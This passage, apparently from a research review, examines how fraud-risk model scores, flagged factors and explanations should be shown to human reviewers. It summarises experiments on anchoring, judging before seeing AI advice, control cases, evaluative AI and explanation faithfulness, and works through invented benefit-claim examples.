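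The ranked list from a fingerprint database also gets a 4 for biasing power, but examiners may need it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would compare them all and record a conclusion before seeing the computer's rankings and scores, and would have to justify any later change in writing.

A fraud agency could treat a risk score in the same way, because the score is relevant to the decision but could bias how the reviewer reads the file. Flagged factors are harder to classify. The reviewer needs to know the age of a bank account from the start, but the fact that it raised the risk score is information about the model and can wait. An agency can therefore withhold the list of factors at first and still show the facts behind it.

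### Tests of delaying information

Two recent experiments tested whether a delay protects the final judgement, and neither found that it did. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most without experience in risk assessment, considered a fictitious man convicted of raping a colleague. They filled in part of a standard scale based on his age and criminal record, which put his risk of reoffending below average. They then said whether their own assessment would be lower than, equal to or higher than the scale's.

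One group received only the facts the scale required, and 48% of them departed from its result. A second group also read incriminating details that the scale does not use, such as a lack of empathy for the victim, before filling it in. In this group, 76% departed from the result. A third group read the same details only after completing the scale and learning the result, and 72% still departed from it. In every group, nearly all the departures were upwards.

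The delay may also have helped people with an earlier step, filling in the scale. Of those who filled it in before reading the details, 79% did so correctly, compared with 68% of those who had already read them. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But Oberlader and Verschuere did not test this difference, and the longer text may simply have distracted those who read the details first.

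In the other experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Information about the case did not affect the criteria scores, even when people read it first, but it strongly biased the overall judgement. Delaying the information did not reduce this bias. Recording a first judgement may therefore be useful mainly because an agency can consult it if the final decision turns out to be wrong.

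Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the first experiment only delayed irrelevant details, whereas their method would exclude them completely. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists often use such details because they have little guidance on what to consider. They accept that they tested only the delay and not other parts of the method, such as documenting each change of mind.

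The objection matters for fraud review because the delayed information would be relevant there. A reviewer who reconsiders after seeing a well-calibrated score may be right to do so, whereas participants who raised their assessment because of the details were moving away from a tested scale. The two experiments therefore suggest that a delay may achieve little, but they didn't test delaying a score or a list of factors.

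### Judging before seeing AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on-screen versions with 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained its suggestions. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

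In one version, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table compares these versions with working alone and with seeing the suggestion and explanation immediately. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
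|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| If the AI were right only 20% of the time | 47% | 21% | 35% |

People followed 64% of wrong suggestions without the forcing steps and 48% with them. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also seem to have followed correct suggestions less often. In a queue where only 20% of flags are right, the same reactions would raise accuracy by 14 percentage points, but people would do better still without the AI. Users of such a poor AI would probably learn to distrust it, so the last row may exaggerate the harm.

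The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the versions with a forcing step as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but those differences could be due to chance.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the same choice with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a separate panel of 10 to 13 specialists.

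| | AI shown first | AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

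Radiologists who judged each case before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the clear-cut findings, they were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, judging first would raise accuracy when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, as it is in most fraud queues. But the study had so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance.

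Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output did not take longer on average, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay. The radiologists who saw the AI's output first rated the AI as more useful and felt it had made them faster and more confident. An agency that used the order its staff preferred might therefore choose the one that makes them follow more wrong advice.

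The study also gives an unusually direct estimate of how a flag affects reviewers who can already see the score. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so a sudden jump at 60% in how often radiologists reported findings suggests that the triangle influenced them. The jump was 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's output first and 11 among those who saw it second.

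Since radiologists in the second group changed almost none of their answers after seeing the triangles, most of their 11-point jump must have another cause, perhaps how the researchers fitted the curve. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the triangle's effect. A fraud reviewer who sees a score of 20% might likewise become more suspicious if the screen also marks the case as flagged, even though the mark adds no information. In the X-ray study, the order made much less difference for critical findings, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully.

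Experiments with laypeople have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which requiring participants to make their own prediction first slightly improved accuracy, and an earlier one of their own, which found no difference.

### When the first opinion becomes the anchor

People who judge first can become attached to their own answer. The eight radiologists who saw the AI second made 10,560 first judgements and revised only 70 of them, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was about four percentage points more accurate, which implies it was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. Unless the radiologists could tell which advice was wrong, they should have revised far more often.

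An order effect alone does not show which group is biased. Both groups ended up with the same X-ray and the same AI assessment, so an ideal radiologist would have given the same answers in either order. The radiologists may have anchored on whichever assessment came first, the AI's or their own. A simpler possible explanation for the few revisions is that radiologists did not want to reopen a finished form with 33 entries.

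The puzzle experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fit this objection. When students answered alone first, then seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by about 13 points. In the experiment that showed students everything at once, those with AI help scored at least 29 points higher than those working alone. The two experiments used different students and differed in other ways, so timing may explain only part of the gap.

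How much people revise also depends on the advice. In the 2025 experiment by von Felten and colleagues, everyone diagnosed a patient before seeing the AI's answer. People whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 55% of the time on average when the AI was trained on balanced data, but only 12% of the time when it was trained on far too many dengue cases. The researchers had chosen the examples so that both models were right equally often. People may have noticed that the second AI kept suggesting the same disease and started ignoring its advice.

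Flags are even more one-sided, since every flag suggests fraud. Reviewers who have already decided to approve a request may learn to ignore the flag, including in the one in five cases where it is right. This would protect honest applicants but let some frauds through.

Most research on AI advice cannot settle which order is better. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed people the advice from the start, so at most four could compare the two orders.

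### Control cases and the share of fraud in the queue

Control cases can keep reviewers from presuming guilt, as an interviewee at one Dutch agency pointed out. Suppose 80% of an agency's flags are correct, half the queue is control cases, and 2% of the control cases are fraudulent. The share of fraud in the queue then falls from 80% to 41%, so an unexplained address is no longer a near-certain sign of guilt.

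The share of guilty cases affects which mistakes people make. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* summarises an experiment by Growns and Kukucka, in which people missed more matching fingerprints when matches were rare and made more false identifications when matches were common. In *You shall not pass*, people checking faces against identity documents made more errors on the rarer type of case, both when 20% of the pairs were mismatches and when 20% were matches.

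By this pattern, reviewers in a queue with 20% fraud should already lean towards missing fraud, and control cases would push them further in that direction. If half the queue consists of control cases, only 11% of requests are fraudulent. Suppose the reviewer finds a document that is ten times as common among fraudulent requests. Starting from 20%, the document raises the probability of fraud to about 71%, above the 67% threshold for declining in the earlier example. The probability rises to only about 55% if it starts from 11%, so the reviewer approves the request.

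A reviewer who reasons this way isn't making a mistake, because they cannot tell a flagged request from a control case and have to start from the average for the whole queue. That average is too low for flagged requests and too high for control cases. The loss is smaller if the file shows that a request is unusual, as the new account and the address mismatch do in the benefit case.

In any queue, control cases can also be used to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse honest applicants. Suppose reviewers decline 11% of control cases, and an independent estimate puts fraud among control cases at 2%. Even if reviewers declined every fraudulent case, at least 9% of the sample are honest applicants whom they wrongly refused. This calculation requires a sound estimate of the base rate, but no further investigation of individual cases. Honest applicants whom the model flags are probably refused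 more often, because their files look more suspicious.

Fingerprint researchers have tested a related method, in which the examiner receives the suspect's print together with others that are known not to match. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), people acting as examiners said that the suspect's print matched in 27% of cases with this method and 48% with the standard one. The method did not significantly improve their ability to tell matches from non-matches. It made them more cautious about the suspect, and when they chose one of the added prints, it revealed an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

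Control cases might similarly change how readily reviewers decline a request without improving their ability to recognise fraud.

### The benefit case in stages

In a staged version of the benefit case, the reviewer would record a judgement before seeing each piece of the model's output. The entries below are invented.

| Stage | New information | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reading | The file, without the flag, score or factors | Approve; 4% chance of fraud; fairly sure; tenancy agreement looks genuine |
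| Disclosure of factors | New bank account, address mismatch, late-night application | Had missed the mismatch with another government record; now 8% |
| Check | Call to the landlord | Landlord confirms the tenancy; government record is out of date |
| Disclosure of score | Risk score of 20% | Approve; 3%; report the outdated address |

The first entry shows what the reviewer thought before the model could influence this case. It also lets an auditor detect double counting. The reviewer had already considered the new account and the late hour, so only the mismatch is new evidence. The mismatch multiplies the odds of fraud by about 2.2, which justifies a rise from 4% to about 8%. A reviewer who counted all three factors again would reach an estimate of about a third, and the log would show that no new evidence supported most of the increase.

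The reviewer sees the score last because they can check the factors without it, but it can still help correct their estimate. A score of 20% doesn't reflect the tenancy agreement, which lowers the risk to about 5%, or the landlord's answer, which lowers it further. If the reviewer still put the risk at 30% after considering both, the score would be a good reason to reconsider.

A reviewer who learns that the landlord has never heard of the applicant should be free to change an approval to a refusal, however confident the first entry was. A forensic laboratory can forbid such changes because the print stays the same, whereas a fraud reviewer keeps collecting evidence. The agency could still adapt the rule about confident judgements by asking for a second blind reading whenever a reviewer reverses one without citing new evidence.

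Some evidence suggests that people benefit from updating an estimate step by step. Luan, Schooler and Tan (2019), in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, had professional jewellers estimate diamond prices and car salespeople estimate cars' fuel economy. Most were more accurate when they received the facts one at a time and adjusted their estimate after each, probably because this makes the facts easier to combine. A fraud file contains many more facts, some of which contradict each other.

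Disclosing the factors also reveals which cases were flagged, because control cases have no factors to disclose. An agency that compares flagged requests with control cases must therefore use the reviewers' first entries, not their final decisions. The experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggested that first answers can drift towards a biased model, so even the first entries may stop being independent over time. With the balanced model, people instead chose the rare disease less often as they gained experience. Whether this learning does harm depends on the quality of the model.

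The procedure suits a caseworker better than a payments analyst, who has about a minute for each case. The analyst could still record a provisional decision with one click before the score appears.

### What full blindness loses

A reviewer who never sees the model's output, as at DWP, cannot be anchored on it and does not learn its patterns, but also cannot notice when one of the model's reasons is wrong. In the benefit case, a blind reviewer might read the tenancy agreement and approve the request without learning that an outdated address had helped trigger the review. Nobody would correct the address, and the same applicant could be flagged again.

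The loss is greater when the error is only in the model's data. Suppose that data lists a ten-year-old bank account as two weeks old. The file shows the correct age, so a blind reviewer sees nothing unusual and approves the request. A reviewer with the list would see "new bank account" next to a statement from ten years ago and could report the fault. If the fault affects thousands of accounts, one report could spare many people a review, while blind reviewers would keep clearing the flagged requests one by one.

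The pattern of blind decisions can show that something is wrong, as when DWP found that its model referred some groups too often. But the pattern only emerges over many cases, and it doesn't identify the faulty data. After the decision, someone other than the blind reviewer could look for the fault by comparing the listed factors with the file. They would need access to both, and time to check approved requests as well as refused ones, because a faulty reason is most likely to turn up in a case the reviewer cleared.

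Blind review also withholds useful information about the applicant. The factors can point to something the reviewer has overlooked, like the address mismatch in the staged example. If the landlord had denied knowing the applicant, a blind reviewer who missed the mismatch would have paid a fraudster.

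## Experiments on what an explanation should contain

An agency that shows reviewers the model's reasons must still choose how to present them. The usual list of flagged factors contains only grounds for suspicion. A display could also give reviewers reasons to doubt the flag, an idea that comes from experiments on how people can correct their own biases.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with studies that contradict them and end up more convinced of their original view. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not prevent this. Telling another group to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. In a second experiment,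 people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. Materials that drew attention to the opposite personality also reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair, which suggests that a well-designed screen could partly replace an instruction.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a similar method against anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). German car experts valued a used car after hearing a suggested price of 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Some first had to give reasons against that price, which reduced the gap between the high and low groups' valuations by roughly two-thirds.

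The method can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten, which is difficult, became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. Requiring reviewers to list ten innocent explanations for a fraud flag could strengthen their suspicion in the same way, so asking for one or two would be safer.

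Keeping an open mind may not be enough either. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. By analogy, a reviewer who quickly suspects a stolen identity may do no harm if they then call the landlord to test that suspicion.

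### Six ways to show the same request

The table shows how six kinds of display might present the invented benefit request. The past cases are also invented.

| Display | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Incriminating factors only | New bank account, address mismatch, late-night application |
| Factors for and against | The same three factors, with nothing in the applicant's favour |
| Similar past cases | Twenty similar requests, four of them fraudulent |
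| Contrastive explanation | A matching address would lower the score to 10%, an older account to 6% |
| Evidence without a verdict | The bank statement, both address records and the tenancy agreement |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against fraud, a recent move and other honest explanations |

A list of only incriminating factors can make different applicants look the same. Suppose a second applicant has the same three factors but also a long, steady work record, which contributes −0.8. This applicant's score is 10%, compared with 20% for the first, but the list is identical. Adding the factors against fraud would reveal the difference. It would not help the first applicant, because the tenancy agreement was never in the model's data. A reviewer might even take the empty column to mean that there is no evidence in this person's favour.

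The contrastive explanation saves the reviewer from working out how much a successful check should lower the score. The figure for an older account is less useful than the one for a matching address, because the account really is new. Miller objects that contrastive explanations usually justify the machine's answer by giving the evidence for it and against the alternatives. A contrast that shows what would clear the applicant partly avoids this problem.

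Similar past cases show the reviewer how often such suspicions proved correct. Weerts and colleagues built a display of these cases for the Dutch bank Rabobank. It plots the alert among similar past transactions, coloured by whether they were fraudulent or legitimate. In a simulation, the researchers assumed that users would judge an alert by its neighbours and give closer ones more weight. On the bank's data, this method mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own score did. The best results came from matching transactions by their SHAP contributions, so that the neighbours were cases the model had scored for similar reasons.

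The simulation cannot show what real analysts would do. Four analysts who tried the display rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but the researchers did not test their decisions. The display also needed about 20 neighbours to outperform the score on the fraud data. With only a few, it would often include no frauds, just by chance. At an agency like DWP, the colours would also mark as fraud any claims that earlier reviewers had wrongly refused.

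### Evidence for each explanation

Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the user chooses an option to examine and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system can first narrow the options to a few likely ones, but it does not have to recommend an answer. In Miller's example, a doctor looking at a skin lesion sees three likely diagnoses out of seven. The lesion's location and colour are evidence for one of them, a type of skin cancer, and its asymmetric shape is evidence against it.

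Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put this into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a fact *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

This is the log likelihood ratio from the benefit example, where a new account adds 1.4 to the case for fraud.

With only two hypotheses, fraud and honesty, separate columns of weights would repeat the same numbers with opposite signs. A third hypothesis can add information. Suppose that 2% of applicants are fraudsters, 5% are honest people who have just moved and 93% are other honest people. Suppose also that 40% of the fraudsters, 50% of the movers and 8% of the others have new accounts. A new account then has a weight of +1.4 for fraud but +1.8 for a recent move. An ordinary list would show only the weight for fraud, so the reviewer would not learn that the new account also points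 strongly to an innocent explanation.

Adding up weights does not capture every relation between facts. For example, if the landlord confirms the address, there is no longer any reason to count the mismatch. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these systems on computational argumentation, a field that models how arguments support or attack one another. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not include an experiment.

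### Trials of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked people to judge from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it, while another saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and chose the AI's answer less often when it was wrong, but also slightly less often when it was right.

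Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested a display closer to a fraud screen. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group could click to see SHAP contributions for and against this, as bars and in words. Kornowicz measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The evaluative group scored 0.230, people working alone 0.200 and people who saw only the AI's probability 0.173. These differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that evaluative AI helped.

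*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, 82.0% of people who saw arguments for and against chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw a single suggestion. This second difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five percentage points.

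At those rates, the two-sided display produces more correct answers unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The flags in the benefit example are right far less often than that. However, the comparison is between two forms of AI help, so it does not show that the better one beats working alone. Participants who saw the two-sided arguments did not write better justifications. When the AI had suggested too broad a law, 91.7% of them chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single suggestion. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect reviewers who understand a case better to treat the applicant more leniently.

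Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether AI help can shift people's judgments in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured how well people distinguished true themes from false ones and how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But people needed less evidence when the AI made a recommendation, and less still when it also explained the recommendation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone.

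The shift with an explained recommendation was 0.34 on the study's scale. If fraud reviewers normally decline 70% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones, the same shift would raise those rates to about 81% and 17%. Among 1,000 requests, 200 of them fraudulent, reviewers would decline about 21 more fraudulent requests and about 58 more honest ones.

A lower threshold is not always a mistake. Participants were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present, so needing less evidence may have brought some of them closer to a sensible standard. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but this is weak evidence about fraud analysts because all the participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about such puzzles.

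| Trial | Choice | Accuracy with evaluative AI | Average or median time, compared with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Three price ranges | Better | No increase, according to Kornowicz |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Several laws | Better when the AI was wrong | 236 seconds, compared with 204 |
| Kornowicz | Above or below the median | No clear difference | 52 seconds, compared with 41 |
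| Benk and Miller | Theme present or absent | No clear difference | 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 |

Evaluative AI improved accuracy in the two trials with more than two options but not in the two with a yes-or-no choice. Its benefit may come from drawing attention to alternatives that people would otherwise overlook, but the four trials differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. If it is correct, a fraud screen with columns headed "fraud" and "not fraud" would achieve little, while one that named specific alternatives, such as a recent move or an outdated record, might help.

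### Evidence compared with explanation

A screen could also show the documents and leave the reasoning to the reviewer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) separated documents from explanations in a fact-checking experiment. For each of eight claims, 208 people saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was and two documents they could open. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

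| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, but people who had them opened fewer documents. Opening fewer documents did little harm in this experiment, but it could do more in a fraud file if the explanation left out the tenancy agreement. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and noticed errors in the AI's logic when the two did not match.

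Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so its results don't show how much the documents themselves improved decisions. But in an early version of the task, which asked whether a claim was true and had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. A fraud reviewer with enough time and good documents might also have little use for the model's reasons.

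Raw evidence can mislead too. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, some participants looked for other signs of reliability. One said that numbers and data usually made them side with the AI. A precise figure in a fraud file could likewise persuade a reviewer more than it should.

### Partial explanations and confidence

A system can mark the relevant passage instead of arguing for a conclusion. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods in a study of 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, who judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right 80% of the time. Written reasons made people more likely to follow its mistakes, while highlighting had no significant effect on this. Neither improved accuracy. The trained tutors spent about 6 seconds on each case with the AI's answer alone, 10 with written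 reasons and 11 with highlighting.

Another partial display shows the reasons but hides the answer. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which this led to better decisions and more learning. But Le and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was always correct, so people had no wrong answers to follow. In Le and colleagues' own trial, people who saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction rejected more correct predictions than people who saw the evidence for every option. Hiding the answer on a fraud screen would conceal little, because a list of incriminating factors makes the answer obvious.

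Showing the AI's confidence helps only if the confidence is informative. Warren and colleagues chose claims for which the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. People still used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones, which is understandable because they could not have known that the certainty was uninformative. A badly calibrated risk score would therefore probably influence reviewers much as a good one does, so an agency has to check the calibration before showing them the score.

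### When a factor stands in for something else

A reviewer who sees "non-UK national" in the list of factors can tell that the model discriminates, and can object. But a model can produce the same result through a proxy, a feature closely associated with a protected characteristic such as nationality or sex. In the benefit example, people who have just arrived in the country will often have a new bank account. If the model used that feature instead, the list would show only "new bank account", which looks harmless.

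Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice the difference. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had biased against women. It approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

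Explanations helped people recognise the unfairness when the list included gender, but not when it included the university. In both versions, people with explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's predictions, so seeing the unfair reason was not enough to stop people from acting on it. Some adopted the model's assessment of the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

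Explanations also made people more accurate, but the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the model's bias counted as accurate. An agency that judged reviewers against its own biased past decisions would see the same misleading improvement.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model approved too few women. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Among people who saw universities and explanations, these disclosures increased approvals of women and narrowed the gap between the sexes. But people who received both explanations and disclosures were no fairer overall in their decisions than people who received neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

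If a fraud agency hid the factors, reviewers would not learn from the model to treat new accounts as suspicious, but they also could not report an openly discriminatory factor. A proxy is hard to spot in a single file even when the screen lists it, so someone has to compare many cases across groups, as DWP did. If the agency shows the factors, Goyal and colleagues' results support adding a note that new accounts are also common among recent arrivals.

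### Lists that misstate the model's reasons

A reviewer can use a list to catch a model's error only if the list describes what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and useful if it helps people do their task. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

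Suppose the outdated address record accounts for most of a 20% score, but a language model writes a summary that attributes the score to the new account and the late hour because they sound more like fraud. The reviewer confirms both facts, declines the request and never calls the landlord. The summary is convincing and its facts are true, but it omits the outdated address, the one error the reviewer could have found.

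A model's odd reasons can be the most valuable ones. The word "Posting" revealed the flaw in Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier because it made no sense as evidence of religion. A system that rewrites the model's reasons to sound sensible would remove this kind of clue.

Reviewers cannot reliably detect an unfaithful list by reading it. The merchant's fraud analysts were less confident when they saw randomly chosen features, but about as accurate as with genuine explanations. The agency can check a list better by changing a listed factor and scoring the case again. In the benefit example, changing the address to one that matches should lower the score from 20% to about 10%. If the score does not change, the list is wrong about the mismatch's role, at least in a model that adds up its factors. If the factors interact, the agency would have to change several together.

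Evidence can help the reviewer decide the case even if the model never used it. The tenancy agreement belongs on an evaluative screen because it bears on whether the applicant is honest, but it does not explain the score. If the screen mixes such evidence with the model's factors without labelling which is which, the reviewer may assume that the score already reflects the agreement and fail to lower the estimate.

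### Whether reviewers have time to read both sides

Miller accepts that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations. Miller proposes it for important, infrequent decisions, where the person responsible has time to explore the options. The extra 32 seconds in Sekwenz and colleagues' trial would add less than 3% to a twenty-minute review, but more than 60% to the 51 seconds that the merchant's analysts took with a score.

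Reviewers may also leave the evidence unread. In Kornowicz's trial, only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened evidence in every round, despite a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. They later mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics when describing their decisions, compared with 3.1 among people working alone. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

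People seem more likely to check source documents when they are easy to open. Almost two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having the documents in the same window. Fewer fraud reviewers will probably look at a tenancy agreement if they have to log in to another database to find it.

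Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the two-sided display only in uncertain or high-risk cases. A fraud agency could require it only when a reviewer is about to decline a request. In the earlier invented example, reviewers without the display declined 220 of 1,000 requests. Spending an extra 32 seconds on each of those 220 would take about two hours, compared with almost nine hours for the whole queue. But hurried reviewers would then have a reason to approve requests, since approving would avoid the extra step.
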